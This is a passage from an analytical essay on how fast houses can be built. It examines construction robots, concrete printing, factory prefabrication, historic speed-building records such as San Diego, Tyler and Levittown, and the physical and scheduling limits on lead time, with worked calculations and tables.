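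$$\frac{270}{36} = 7.5 \text{ hours}$$

This agrees with what happened in the United States, where FBR's machine built the structure of a house in one shift with a crew of three, according to Quartr's *FBR (FBR) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). An experienced bricklayer lays 10 m² a day, according to TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, so one person would need 27 working days.

Laying the same walls in ten minutes would take 45 of these trucks, all reaching over one plot without their booms colliding. The adhesive would still need 45 minutes to set. People also have to load the pallets, install the metal ties that hold the wall together and check the quality.

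Hadrian X has spent very little time laying blocks for paying customers. La República's *Más de 300 ladrillos por hora* (2026) cites a running total from FBR's website of 168,853 blocks and 14,293 m² of wall. At 285 blocks an hour, that is about 590 hours of work, although FBR already had a working prototype in 2015. The AMOVEO order adds 150 hours over two years. FBR's revenue in its 2025 financial year was only $1.31 million, and Quartr reports that the company cut its costs by about 70 percent.

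Price is one reason the machine is little used. Lazarus (2026), in *He sold his last company to Palantir*, gives its price as nearly $6 million and argues that contractors won't risk that much on unproven technology.

### Slower robots that lay more

WLTR, a robot arm on a mobile base, lays special flat bricks with adhesive foam. The Austrian brickmaker Wienerberger developed it with KM Robotics, and the French construction company Bouygues tested it near Paris in late 2026. It laid 5 to 6 m² an hour, with peaks of 10, according to Estado de Minas' *Robô pedreiro em testes na França promete acelerar a construção de muros* (2026). Bouygues plans to use it on real sites in early 2027.

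That is about a sixth of Hadrian X's speed, yet the 12 WLTR robots in service have laid more than 55,000 m² of wall, nearly four times Hadrian X's total. They have worked on more than 100 projects in six countries. Contractors rent the robot with an operator, so they don't have to buy a machine and find enough work for it. They pay by the amount of wall laid, at about the cost of ordinary labour.

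Claims about WLTR need as much caution as those about Hadrian X. Fix Radio, a British station for tradespeople, repeats a figure of up to 200 m² a day, but the maximum reported from France is 60 m² a day. At the speed in the French trial, 200 m² would take at least 33 hours.

Monumental's robots are slower still, but they use the same bricks and mortar a contractor would use, so building inspectors have nothing new to approve. A crew is three small electric robots. One picks up bricks with one arm and squeezes out mortar with the other, while the second brings bricks and the third brings mortar. Mortar was hard to engineer for because it sometimes behaves like a solid and sometimes like a liquid. Monumental's nozzle adjusts its vibration and flow as it works, according to IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026).

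In July 2025, a Monumental robot laid about 350 bricks a day, compared with about 600 for a human bricklayer, according to Fakti's *Robots are replacing bricklayers in the Netherlands* (2025), which relays a Dutch television report. The company may have made its robots faster since then, and it has expanded its fleet to more than 150, enough for about 50 crews of three. The robots have helped build over 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain, nearly half of them in the three months before July 2026. That is roughly one home per crew in three months, though some crews also worked on a school, a hotel and canal walls.

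Knutsson, writing for Fox News in 2024, put the price of a Monumental robot at $25,000. For the price of one Hadrian X, a builder could buy about 240 of them, enough for 80 crews, which would lay 28,000 bricks a day at the 2025 rate. Hadrian X averages 174 blocks an hour, equivalent to 800 ordinary bricks an hour, or 6,400 in an eight-hour day. The Monumental robots would therefore lay more than four times as many bricks per dollar of machinery, although 80 crews need far more supervisors than one Hadrian X. They look like the better purchase for a builder with many houses to finish, but they don't help build one house in minutes, because 80 crews can't work around the same walls.

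Human masons still finish the joints, smooth the mortar and fit the wall ties, according to Knutsson. They also install the lintels, the beams that carry the wall over doors and windows. At first they also built the corners, which the robots couldn't build. Monumental paid for that work and charged the contractor for a complete wall.

### Printing walls in concrete

A concrete printer makes a wall without bricks or moulds. The process has a few basic steps.

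1. A mixer combines cement, sand, water and additives. The mix has to be fluid enough to pump but stiff enough to keep its shape.
2. A pump pushes it through a hose to a nozzle, which hangs from a frame over the house or sits on the end of a robot arm.
3. The nozzle follows the line of the wall and lays a strip of concrete, usually a few centimetres wide and a centimetre or more high.
4. After a full circuit, the nozzle rises by the height of one layer and starts again. The layer below must be firm enough to carry the new one but fresh enough to bond with it.
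5. Workers add steel where the design requires it, and place lintels over the openings.

Much of the development has gone into the concrete mix. 3D Printing Industry's *Titan America Launches xForm3D, a 3D Printable Concrete Technology* describes a mix that sets quickly so the printer can keep printing, and another that the Swiss company Holcim reinforces with synthetic fibres. COBOD, a Danish printer maker, lets its customers choose the material. One of its printers made a building at Kamp C, in Belgium, from concrete with metal fibres, which reduced the need for steel mesh.

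The printing time is easy to estimate. Let $L$ be the total length of the walls, $H$ their height, $h$ the height of a layer and $v$ the speed of the nozzle. A printed wall usually has an inner and an outer face, so the nozzle travels $2L$ per layer and needs $H/h$ layers. The time is

$$t = \frac{2LH}{hv}$$

Suppose a small house has 60 m of wall, 2.7 m high, printed in 2 cm layers by a nozzle moving at 0.2 m/s. Each layer takes five minutes, so the 135 layers take 11.25 hours.

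The time in a headline like "printed in 24 hours" is how long the nozzle is moving, which produces only bare walls. It usually leaves out the foundation, setting up the printer, and any nights and rainy days between printing sessions. To print these walls in ten minutes, the nozzle would have to move at 27 m/s, and each layer would have about four seconds to stiffen before the next one arrived.

Real projects take much longer than the formula implies. SlashGear's *California Let Robots Build An Entire Neighborhood, Here's What Happened To Prices* reports that the company 4Dify took 24 days to print its first house of 1,000 square feet (93 m²) in Yuba County, California, and expected later ones to take as little as ten. Even at eight hours a day, 24 days is 192 hours, more than eight times the estimate above. Stops for cleaning, repairs and weather probably explain much of the gap, and a crew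 should get better at avoiding them.

After the printer finishes, the house still needs a roof, any upper floors, windows and doors, wiring, pipes, heating and ventilation, the whole interior and an inspection.

Printing can make some of these jobs harder. The RIBA Journal notes that the Kamp C design left no spaces in the walls for pipes and cables, though a designer could include such spaces.

The remaining work also limits how much money printing can save. The Texan company ICON, the largest in the field, expects its Titan printer to make walls for about $20 per square foot, compared with $30 to $35 for ordinary walls, according to *ICON Opens Sales of Its Titan Construction 3D Printer*. But 4Dify listed its first house at $375 per square foot, while the median in the county was $268.

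Printed houses are very rare. ICON had printed more than 245 structures by March 2026 and was approaching 300 by October, according to *With Its Latest $200M Round, ICON May Be Running Away*. That is about 90 a year, or about 0.01 percent of the 900,000 single-family houses Americans complete annually. The true share of printed houses could be somewhat higher because other companies print them too, although some of ICON's structures are in Mexico and some aren't houses, which lowers it. Even if the true share were ten times this estimate, it would be only 0.1 percent.

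Nearly all of ICON's early rivals have failed. The printer maker Alquist sold 14 machines in April and called it one of the largest known sales in the United States (Alquist, 2026). The consultant Stephan Mansour blames a lack of suitable business models and practical ways to fit printing into ordinary construction, according to *PALFINGER and ICON Partner to Push 3D Printed Construction Into Heavy Industry*. ICON now sells printers to builders instead of doing all the printing itself, and the first deliveries are due in early 2027. This could quickly increase the number of printed houses if the builders find enough customers.

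### Timber frames from factories

Most new American houses have timber frames, which bricklaying robots and concrete printers don't build. Companies such as BotBuilt, in North Carolina, and Promise Robotics, in Canada, automate framing indoors. Software turns the architect's drawing into a list of timber pieces and nail positions. A saw cuts the pieces, and robot arms lay them on a table and nail them into panels. A truck takes the panels to the plot, where a crew stands them up and joins them.

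The method avoids most of the problems of an outdoor site because the timber arrives at a known place on a flat table. Some of the wood is bent or twisted, so the robots still need cameras to find its shape or clamps to correct it. Electricians, plumbers and roofers have much the same work as before.

Factories can also install rooms and fittings, as Sekisui has done in Japan for decades. Reframe Systems, an American company, wants to build entire homes in small robotic factories and has raised $40 million to open more of them, according to Wessling. Investors are wary because of Katerra, which tried to bring the whole construction supply chain into one company, raised over $1 billion, and went bankrupt in 2021. When orders stop, a contractor can hire fewer carpenters, but the owner of a framing factory still has to pay for the building and robots.

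FBR and AMOVEO plan to combine on-site robots with factory construction. Hadrian X would lay the walls on the plot, and AMOVEO's factory would supply a finished core with the kitchen, bathroom, laundry and air conditioning. This division makes sense because the core involves much of the detailed work that site robots can't do. The companies hope to win contracts for about 200 homes within a year, but their agreement on the joint system isn't binding.

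### Plaster and drywall

Inside a timber house, workers screw drywall (sheets of plaster between layers of paper) to the frame. They cover the joints with tape and a paste called joint compound, wait for it to dry, add more coats and sand the surface smooth. Canvas, a San Francisco company, built a worker-controlled robot that sprays the compound in a single step. The company says this cut the job from four or five days to one day of spraying and one of sanding (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *Oshkosh acquires core technology developed by Canvas*).

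The saving in labour is smaller than the saving in days, because crews usually spend much of the time waiting for coats to dry. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that JLG, a maker of lifting platforms owned by the American manufacturer Oshkosh, announced in January 2026 that it had bought Canvas and its technology. A newer company, Origin, has raised $20 million to teach its robot other trades. *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) repeats the speed claim, but the comparison depends on whether the human crew's time includes drying.

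The Chinese company Weibuild makes a plastering robot that sprays, levels and smooths plaster in one pass at about 50 m² an hour. An experienced plasterer covers 30 to 50 m² a day, according to Sözcü's *İnşaat ustalarının işini elinden alacak*. The company also claims the robot covers 708 m² in a working day, which would take over 14 hours at 50 m² an hour. The robot works best on large flat walls, and people still have to plaster curves, ornaments and other fine details.

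Few robots do the other finishing work. Some drill holes, including one on a building site mentioned in the Dutch television report. People still wire the sockets, connect the taps and fit the kitchen. These tasks involve small parts, tight spaces and flexible cables, which are also difficult for robots in the laboratory.

### Why a building site is harder than a factory

A factory has a level floor, constant light and parts in fixed positions. On a building site, each brick goes in a different place, and the building changes every day. Al Khafaji told IO+ that even an experienced person handed a brick can't say offhand where it goes.

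Materials vary too. A few weeks before one of Monumental's first jobs, the company learned that the bricks would be black. Its vision software, trained on red and lighter bricks, couldn't recognise black ones, so the engineers had to collect new images and retrain it. Without that notice, the robot would have stood idle on the day.

Subcontractors and late materials can also cause delays. A dozen or more subcontractors may work on one house, and each depends on the others. Al Khafaji points out that even good robots can't help if the bricks haven't arrived. Such delays matter little to a bricklaying company with several sites, but they would make it impossible to build a house in minutes.

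Humanoids could in principle cope with this variety better than single-trade machines, but there is little evidence so far that they can do it on a real site. In 2018, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology showed a humanoid called HRP-5P that picked up a sheet of plasterboard, carried it to a wall and screwed it in place. The wall was in a laboratory mock-up of a house, and finishing a room takes much more than putting up one board. Humanoids have become much better since then, but even in factories most are still on trial.

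Al Khafaji has good reason to be optimistic about construction robots, but he thinks fully autonomous homebuilding is probably "a matter of decades" away. His robots have worked outdoors for several years, which gives his estimate some weight, though it may be too cautious if general models for robots keep improving as fast as they did in late 2026.

### How much of the labour the machines cover

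This is a rough estimate of how much labour these machines could save on a masonry house. Vernon estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. A bricklayer who lays 10 to 20 m² a day needs about 110 to 220 hours for 270 m² of wall, or 2 to 14 percent of the total. The higher rate follows from Fix Radio's claim that 200 m² is ten times human output. Sözcü reports that two plasterers need three to four days for a standard flat, or 48 to 64 hours between them, which is 1 to 4 percent of the total. Digging and marking out add perhaps 1 percent each at most.

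At the high end, the machines cover about a fifth of the labour. If they cover a share $f$ and work $k$ times as fast as people, the hours that remain are

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{k}$$

of the original number. With $f = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, that is 82 percent. Making the machines infinitely fast would only bring it down to 80 percent, so a faster bricklaying robot now helps much less than a slow robot that could do the wiring.

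The shares in the table assume that the machines need no crew, which flatters them. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Stage | Best machine rate | Human rate | Share of the house's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | about the same as with a driver | about 144 m³ an hour with a 1 m³ bucket (assumed) | under 1% |
| Marking out | – | – | about 1% or less |
| Bricklaying | 36 m² an hour (Hadrian X, factory test) | 10–20 m² a day | 2–14% |
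| Concrete printing | walls of a 93 m² house in 24 days (4Dify) | – | replaces the bricklaying |
| Timber framing in a factory | – | – | replaces the bricklaying in timber houses; share unknown |
| Plastering | 50 m² an hour (Weibuild's claim) | 30–50 m² a day | 1–4% |
| Drywall finishing | 2 days per job (Canvas's claim) | 4–5 days per job | replaces the plastering |
| Roofing, windows, wiring, plumbing, kitchens and other work | no machine in regular use | – | about 80% or more |

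## The fastest houses built so far

Human crews hold the speed records for building houses, because machines do at most about a fifth of the labour. In the United States, builders' associations and charities have put up complete family houses in about three hours, with hundreds of workers on one plot. Other builders have used factories or mass production to shorten the time on site or increase the number of houses built, but each house still has a lead time of weeks.

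### San Diego, 1983

In October 1983, San Diego's building industry association staged a contest on two vacant lots to advertise the local trade. Two teams of 300 each built a three-bedroom house of about 1,500 square feet (140 m²) in a time of 2 hours 52 minutes 31 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homes Built Quickly Haunt Buyers*. If everybody worked throughout, one house took

$$300 \times 2.875 \approx 860 \text{ worker-hours}$$

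which is well below Vernon's range of 1,500 to 5,000 hours for a modern house.

The organisers rehearsed by building two more houses on the same street in six hours each. The only accounts of how much they prefabricated are unverified memories posted online. In *4 hour house*, Pohlig (1999) asked an internet newsgroup whether the story was true. Years later, a man who said he had worked on the project as a carpenter replied that he remembered no factory-made components and no nail guns. Each house had three city inspectors, so the crews could correct faults at once. Another man said that his crew had hung, taped and textured the drywall in 28 minutes.

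In *4 hour house*, a builders' forum thread started by mrhodes (2005), people remembered a video of what seems to be the same event. They recalled crews assembling the wall sections and a complete shingled roof in the street, and a crane lifting them into place. Both versions can be true if the work in the street began after the clock started. San Diego's time would then be the full lead time from bare dirt to a finished house.

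The houses had serious faults. Angie and Charles van Gaasbeck paid $90,000 for one of the contest houses in 1984, and on their first night there the hot water pipes burst and flooded a bathroom. The slab was uneven and cracked from end to end. Angie van Gaasbeck blamed poorly graded ground and quick-drying concrete that workers had poured in extreme heat. She also reported buckled walls, crooked door frames and a garden that flooded whenever it rained.

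The buyers of the two practice houses had similar complaints, so another three hours of building time apparently didn't help much. The company that insured the houses against structural defects offered two of the families $10,000 and $14,000, but both refused. The owners of the other contest house found some of the same flaws but called it "livable". If the carpenter's memory is right, these houses had more inspectors than almost any other in the country, so an inspector's approval on the day is weak evidence that a house built very fast is sound.

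### Shelby County, 2002

On 17 December 2002, volunteers in Montevallo, Alabama, built a house for the charity Habitat for Humanity in 3 hours 26 minutes 34 seconds. The San Diego house took 34 minutes less, but *The House That Love Built, Really FAST* (Drummond, 2002), a sponsor's press release, calls the Montevallo house the fastest ever built. *Shelby County Habitat set to break world record* (Shelby County Reporter, 2002) had more accurately described the goal as the record for a Habitat house, which a group in New Zealand then held.

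The rules allowed the organisers to build the foundation, subfloor, walls and roof trusses in advance, according to the Shelby County Reporter's *World's fastest house built in Montevallo* (2002). A factory in Georgia supplied the wall panels and trusses. In *WTCA Member Contributes to Fastest Habitat Home Ever Built*, Maurer (2003) thinks the record would have been impossible without them. Her article appeared in the trade magazine for such components, but the claim is easy to believe. The walls went up in 16 minutes, and a 200-ton crane then set the assembled roof on top.

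The crew worked to a minute-by-minute schedule with three main stages:

- 90 minutes for the walls, roof, windows and porches;
- 90 minutes for the interior walls, cabinets, doors, wiring, plumbing and painting;
- 30 minutes for lights, floor coverings, landscaping and cleaning.

The work that followed the shell took up more than half of the schedule. Faster wall panels could have saved at most 16 minutes.

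Over 150 people worked on the house, for a total of at least 520 worker-hours on 1,200 square feet (111 m²). (The press release gives the area as 12,000 square feet, evidently with an extra zero.) Drummond says the planning and volunteer work for the event took thousands of hours, so the preparation probably took several times as much labour as the build. Timing stopped when a building inspector approved the house.

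### Tyler, 2005

On 1 October 2005, volunteers from the builders' association of Tyler, Texas, finished a three-bedroom house with a two-car garage in 2 hours 52 minutes 29 seconds, beating San Diego by two seconds. The time includes pouring the foundation, landscaping the garden and obtaining the certificate of occupancy, which allows people to move in. Only the roof trusses were ready beforehand, according to Builder's *A New Record*.

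Brian Conaway, a local housebuilder, organised the event, and both of his rehearsals failed. The crews never got past the foundation of the first practice house, and he sent them home from the second with it nowhere near finished. According to Builder, he reorganised the site with two weeks left. Each trade wore its own colour of T-shirt, barriers kept idle people away, and workers could enter and leave the house at only four points. He timed every task so that the trades didn't get in each other's way. He also changed the design so that the crews had less wood to cut.

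Ordinary concrete would have hardened too slowly for the foundation. The supplier instead adapted a mix used to repair highways and airports, and it set in 22 minutes, according to Concrete Decor.

The blog post *home built in 2 hours 54 minites* (2010) reproduces what appears to be the organisers' list of 21 tasks, with the usual time for each and the time it took in Tyler. The Tyler times add up to 4 hours 48 minutes, so many tasks must have overlapped. The table shows one plausible critical path, if each step had to wait for the one before and the electricians and plumbers worked in the walls at the same time.

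| Step | Usual time | Tyler |
|---|---|---|
| Moulds, footings and steel for the foundation | 1 day | 8 min |
| Plumbing under the slab | half a day | 7 min |
| Pouring and finishing the concrete | 1 day | 40 min |
| Marking out the walls | several hours | 10 min |
| Framing the walls | at least 1 day | 15 min |
| Wiring and plumbing in the walls | 1 day | 15 min |
| Insulation | half a day | 10 min |
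| Hanging the drywall | at least 1 day | 15 min |
| Taping and texturing the drywall | at least 4 days | 20 min |
| Painting | 2 days | 10 min |
| Kitchen cabinets | 1 day | 15 min |
| Worktops | half a day | 10 min |
| Total | about 14 days | 175 min |

The total is within three minutes of the actual building time. That is partly luck, since the times are rounded, but it suggests that the roofers, gardeners and other crews finished their work during the steps in the table. Based on an eight-hour day, the crews did the taping and painting 96 times as fast as usual, the framing 32 times as fast, and the concrete only 12 times as fast.

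Tyler had 800 volunteers, or up to 2,300 worker-hours. Many of them must have spent part of the time waiting, because 800 people spread over the whole covered area would have had about a quarter of a square metre each. Tyler had 500 more people than San Diego and finished only two seconds faster, though its house was larger.

| | San Diego | Shelby County | Tyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 h 52 min 31 s | 3 h 26 min 34 s | 2 h 52 min 29 s |
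| Workers | 300 | over 150 | 800 |
| Worker-hours | up to 860 | about 520 | up to 2,300 |
| Area | 140 m² | 111 m² | 209 m², including the garage |
| Worker-hours per m² | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Ready beforehand | probably no factory-made parts | foundation, subfloor, wall panels, trusses | trusses |

Tyler's house seems to have held up better than San Diego's. Conaway told Builder that it and the one practice house the builders eventually completed had needed only one repair visit between them. He had a reason to praise the result, since he was selling a book and leadership courses based on the event, but better concrete and a better-organised site could plausibly explain the difference. He concluded from the event that, in ordinary building, a builder could easily finish a house in a week.

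None of these crews came close to building a house in minutes. Fitting even San Diego's 860 worker-hours into ten minutes would take about 5,200 people working at the same pace, each with about 270 cm² of floor, less than half a sheet of A4 paper. Robots would need to work much faster than these crews or have much less work to do on the plot.

### Eight hours with factory-made parts

An American build in June 2024 moved some of the interior work to a factory as well. A crew from the supplier 84 Lumber put up a two-storey house of 2,400 square feet (223 m²) on the National Mall in Washington in under eight hours. The framing came with windows and doors, and the floor trusses had open webs with room for pipes, wires and air ducts. Installing these services in the trusses cut about four hours from the previous year's time, according to Pro Builder's *SBCA-Led Partnership Builds Home in Record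 Time at Innovation Housing Showcase* (2024).

This result is useful because it came from redesigned parts rather than more volunteers. An 84 Lumber executive said the build was not a gimmick and represented the efficiency of current methods. But the eight hours did not include a permanent foundation or final connections, because the house was on the National Mall only temporarily. The company planned to move it to Virginia afterwards and give it to Habitat for Humanity.

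### Sekisui's three days and forty days

Japanese manufacturers have made fast assembly routine. Sekisui Heim, Sekisui Chemical's housing brand, builds houses from steel-framed modules, each about the size of a room. An average house has 13 modules and 1,400 square feet (130 m²) of floor. Ramapo College's *Sekisui Housing Company Case*, from around 2015, reports that workers at the company's largest plant, near Tokyo, complete 80 percent of the hands-on work on a house in three days.

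The plant makes each house to order, and no two are exactly alike. Modules move along two assembly lines. Those that need little work travel at 2 metres a minute, while kitchens and bathrooms travel at 0.7 metres a minute because they take more labour. Parts arrive in the order workers need them. When a module needs extra work, more people go to that part of the line.

There is no area for repairs, so everything has to fit the first time. An 8-foot steel member may be off by only about 1 mm, and workers check each module's dimensions at about 200 points. This precision is a large part of why building is so fast, since nobody has to trim parts on the plot.

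Robots weld the frames. Kawasaki Robotics, which makes them, describes the system at Sekisui's plant on the island of Kyushu.

1. A robot that can lift 200 kg picks up four steel posts and beams and lays them out as a frame.
2. Two larger robots weld each corner at 8 to 12 points.
3. Four more robots join the frames with the floor and ceiling into a box, with 10 to 14 welds at each corner.

The robots need more than 30 welding programs because a module on the ground floor has to carry more weight than one on the top floor. The renewed plant's output rose 18 percent, from 55 to 65 modules a day, which is enough for five houses of 13 modules each. Assembly needed 20 fewer workers, but people still do much of the other work.

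Trucks usually carry the finished modules to the plot at night, when there is less traffic. A crew bolts them together and seals the joints, and the house is watertight within a day. But the time from signing the contract to receiving the keys averages 40 days.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the contract | The customer and the company design the house, often over months, with about 30 hours of skilled work |
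| The first 30 days | Workers demolish any old house, prepare the ground and usually pour a slab; suppliers make parts, which takes 10 days; the factory builds the modules |
| Delivery day | The crew assembles the modules and makes the house watertight |
| The next 9 days | Workers connect the utilities, finish the interior and landscape the plot |

The three days therefore leave out the suppliers' labour, the design, the groundwork and the finishing. Work also becomes much slower outside the factory. If all of the remaining 20 percent falls in the last nine days, the company completes about 27 percent of the work per day in the fast phase and 2 percent per day in the finishing phase, a twelvefold drop. Faster welding robots would hardly shorten the 40 days, since the factory can build modules while another crew prepares the ground. Robots that could connect pipes and finish interiors would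 save much more time.

Ramapo College notes that Sekisui's competitors work much the same way, so a three-day house is standard for this industry in Japan. By Little's law, a plant that finishes five houses a day with a 40-day lead time has 200 orders under way.

### A house every 16 minutes in Levittown

The best-known example of fast homebuilding is on Long Island, New York, where the developer Levitt & Sons built 17,447 houses between 1947 and 1951. By July 1948 it could build up to 30 houses a day, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, or one every 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. JLC's *Levittown's 'Cellarless' Homes* reports that the 16-minute figure became part of the company's sales pitch.

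William Levitt, who had built barracks for the US Navy, divided the work into 26 steps and gave each to a separate team. The workers in Levittown moved from plot to plot, instead of staying in place as they would on a car assembly line. Levitt paid them by the number of houses they completed and let them work weekends to make up for rainy days, according to *The Pioneering "Levittowner"* (Rybczynski, 2017).

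Levitt's workers did a lot of the work at a central warehouse, where they cut all the lumber to size, assembled the plumbing fixtures and built the staircases. As a result, only 20 percent of the construction work required skilled labour, according to Time's *HOUSING*. Trucks dropped an identical bundle of materials every 100 feet. A digging machine cut the foundation trench for a house in 13 minutes, and more trucks brought the concrete. Meanwhile, crews of two or three worked on other slabs that had already dried.

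The trench alone took most of the 16 minutes, so 16 minutes must be the average time between finished houses, with many crews working side by side. If each of the 26 steps had only one crew of three, a house would have received about 21 worker-hours, far too little even for a cottage of 800 square feet (74 m²).

Sources disagree on how long each house took from start to finish. Designing Buildings gives an average of one day per house, while Vernon says mass builders of the period took under 90 days. The one-day figure may count only the work done after the slab had dried. A total of several weeks fits Time's account better, because each slab had to dry before the crews arrived. If Levitt built 30 houses a day and each took 60 working days, he would have had 1,800 houses under way at once.

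Even the throughput varies between accounts. Time reported in 1950 that a house was finished every 15 minutes, and Rybczynski mentions a boast of one every 11. Time also reported that the company expected to build about 5,500 houses in Levittown in the 1950–51 building year. Over 250 eight-hour working days, that is 22 a day, or one every 22 minutes. The shorter times were probably peaks, and the 11-minute figure may have been mostly salesmanship.

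Some of the shortcuts caused trouble later. There was no insulation or vapour barrier under the slabs, and the copper heating pipes inside them corroded fairly quickly. Many owners stopped using the heating within 15 to 20 years, according to JLC. The problem came more from the slab design than from the pace of the work, and many of Levitt's houses are still in use.

Levitt's method would suit today's construction robots quite well. Each robot does one trade, and building rows of identical houses on flat land would remove much of the variation that makes building sites difficult for robots.

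### Houses that unfold

A folding house leaves the factory with its walls, floor and roof hinged together and folded small enough to fit on a truck. At the site, a crew or motors unfold it, which can take minutes or hours depending on the design.

Opening the box is only the last stage of the structural work. The quoted time usually starts with the box already in position, so it leaves out the days or weeks of factory work, the delivery and any foundation. Afterwards, workers must anchor the house, seal its joints, connect water, sewage and electricity, and get it inspected. Sekisui's modules also arrive nearly complete, and its crews need nine more days for such work after assembly, though a small cabin with simple connections should need less.

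Folding also restricts the design. Hinged panels have to lie flat against each other, so kitchens and bathrooms generally stay in a part that doesn't fold. Most folding houses are small for the same reason. They are a good way to provide shelter quickly after a disaster, because finished units can be stored in advance.

### The cases side by side

San Diego has the strongest claim to a lead time of under three hours, but the claim depends on participants' memories of what they built in advance. Tyler's time is better documented, though its trusses were built beforehand. Only Levittown built "a house in minutes" in any sense, and that describes the average interval between finished houses, not the time each house took.

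| Case | Lead time of one house | Time on site | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 1983 | possibly 2 h 52 min 31 s | 2 h 52 min 31 s | single event |
| Shelby County, 2002 | unknown; includes factory work and the foundation | 3 h 26 min 34 s, plus the foundation | single event |
| Tyler, 2005 | unknown; includes making the trusses | 2 h 52 min 29 s | single event |
| National Mall, 2024 | unknown; includes factory work | under 8 h, plus the move to a permanent site | single event |
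| Sekisui | 40 days from contract to keys | 1 day to assemble and 9 to finish, plus groundwork | about 5 houses a day at the Kyushu plant (calculated) |
| Levittown, 1948 | probably weeks; one source gives a day | nearly the whole lead time | one house every 16 minutes at its peak |
| Folding houses | unknown; includes factory work | minutes or hours to unfold, plus foundation and connections | depends on the factory |

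## What limits how fast a house can be built

Tyler's much larger crew barely beat San Diego's time, so the number of workers can't have been the main limit on Tyler's speed. A house takes time because there is a lot of work to share out and many steps have to wait for others to finish. Together, these set a minimum time from start to finish for any house, whoever builds it.

### The bound on lead time

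Suppose a house needs $W$ hours of work at a person's ordinary speed, and $n$ robots each work $s$ times as fast as a person. Even if no robot is ever idle, the job takes at least $W/(ns)$ hours. It also can't take less time than the critical path, whose length is $C$. The lead time $T$ therefore satisfies

$$T \ge \max\left(C, \frac{W}{ns}\right)$$

A good schedule comes close to this lower bound. Suppose each step needs one robot and no robot stands idle while a step is ready to begin. At any moment, either every robot is busy or every available step is in progress. In the second case, the remaining critical path is getting shorter. The robots can all be busy for at most $W/(ns)$ hours in total, and the critical path can shrink for at most $C$ hours, so the build takes at most $C + W/(ns)$ hours, which is no more than twice the lower bound.

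If a house takes 1,500 hours of work and has a critical path of three hours, about as long as the Tyler build took, 100 robots working at human speed need at least 15 hours to build it. With 500 robots the minimum falls to three hours, and it stays there even with 5,000.

The critical path itself contains both labour and waiting:

$$C = \frac{C_{\text{labour}}}{s} + C_{\text{wait}}$$

Faster robots shorten the labour. They do nothing for the wait while concrete hardens, which only a different material or design can shorten.

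### A hundred robots for a day

Vernon claims that a team of 100 humanoid robots could build most houses in a day. He estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour, and the team would put in 2,400 hours in a day. Even if the robots worked as fast as people, they could finish only houses in the lower part of that range in a day. A 5,000-hour house would take them 50 hours.

Slower robots miss the target for every house in the range. That includes the robots Vernon assumes later in the essay, which work at half speed for 16 hours a day. Today's robots can take ten times as long as a person.

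| Robots | Human hours of work that 100 of them do in a day | Robots needed for a one-day house |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 24 hours a day | 2,400 | 63–208 |
| Half of human speed, 16 hours a day | 800 | 188–625 |
| A tenth of human speed, 24 hours a day | 240 | 625–2,083 |

San Diego's crews offer some support for Vernon, since they used at most 860 worker-hours. If robots could follow a plan that efficient, 100 of them working at half of human speed would need about 17 hours. But Vernon says professionals from all the trades spent months preparing the plan, and the owners' complaints suggest the crews saved some of that time by doing lower-quality work.

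His better argument is that most of the time it takes to build a house is spent waiting. A house usually takes 6 to 12 months, and if the 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour were spread evenly over that time, day and night, an average of only a third to just over half of a worker would be on the site. Crews go home at night, and the house stands empty until the next contractor or inspector has a free day. A robot that can switch from carpentry to plumbing doesn't have to wait for a plumber. Robots could remove most of this waiting without working fast, because it is neither work nor part of the critical path.

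Vernon doubts that building a house in under three hours would ever be economical, but he expects one-day houses to be, partly because builders would no longer need construction loans. He estimates that the same output would require about 1/200 as many active sites, as Little's law implies if the lead time drops from 200 days to one.

### Ten minutes at San Diego's crowding

San Diego's 300 workers had less than half a square metre of floor each, so 300 is a reasonable guess at how many workers can work on a house of that size at once. To finish in 10 minutes instead of 172.5 minutes, each would have to work about 17 times as fast. The time a movement takes is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration, so the same movements would need $17.25^2$, or about 300, times the acceleration.

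Suppose a worker moves a 20 kg sheet of drywall 1.5 m in two seconds, starting and ending at rest.

| | Worker | Robot 17 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 s | 0.12 s |
| Acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 446 m/s², or 45 times gravity |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 26 m/s, or 93 km/h |
| Force on the sheet | 30 newtons | 8,900 newtons |
| Peak power | 45 watts | 230 kW |

The sheet would almost certainly break. Each robot would also need more peak power than the motor of the 20-tonne electric excavator can deliver, and 300 robots would be working within arm's reach of each other. Their motor windings would heat up almost 90,000 times as fast as they would at a worker's pace. Robots therefore won't build a house in ten minutes by doing what carpenters do, only faster.

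### Larger parts and fewer movements

If a house needs $N$ movements, each takes $\tau$ seconds, and $m$ robots can work at once, then the work takes at least

$$T = \frac{N\tau}{m}$$

Cutting the number of movements, $N$, by a factor of 17 saves as much time as cutting the time per movement, $\tau$, by the same factor, and it requires no extra acceleration. San Diego's 860 worker-hours are about 3.1 million worker-seconds, or about 620,000 movements, assuming five seconds per movement. At the same pace, 300 robots could make 36,000 movements in ten minutes, which might be enough for a house that arrives in larger pieces.

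Builders already assemble houses from factory-made panels. Green Building Advisor reports that the American company Blueprint Robotics promises to have a 4,000-square-foot (372 m²) house assembled and watertight within two days. The company's remaining work takes another three or four days and leaves the drywall ready to paint. Another builder has to add the siding and roofing and connect the electricity, water and sewer.

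Companies with robotic factories claim even bigger gains. BotBuilt's robots build a frame in two to five hours, compared with four to five weeks without them, according to Fortune (2024). Slashdot's *Could Home-Building Robots Help Fix the Housing Crisis?* relays a CNN report that a small robotic factory from the British company AUAR can make the panels for a typical house in about a day, compared with four weeks for a framing crew. Those comparisons look generous, because the organisers in Tyler put the ordinary time for framing walls at a day or more. The four weeks probably include upper floors, the roof and a lot of waiting. A crew also has to stand the factory's panels up and join them.

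Factory time also counts towards the lead time, and two hours for a frame is already 12 times the total allowed for a ten-minute house.

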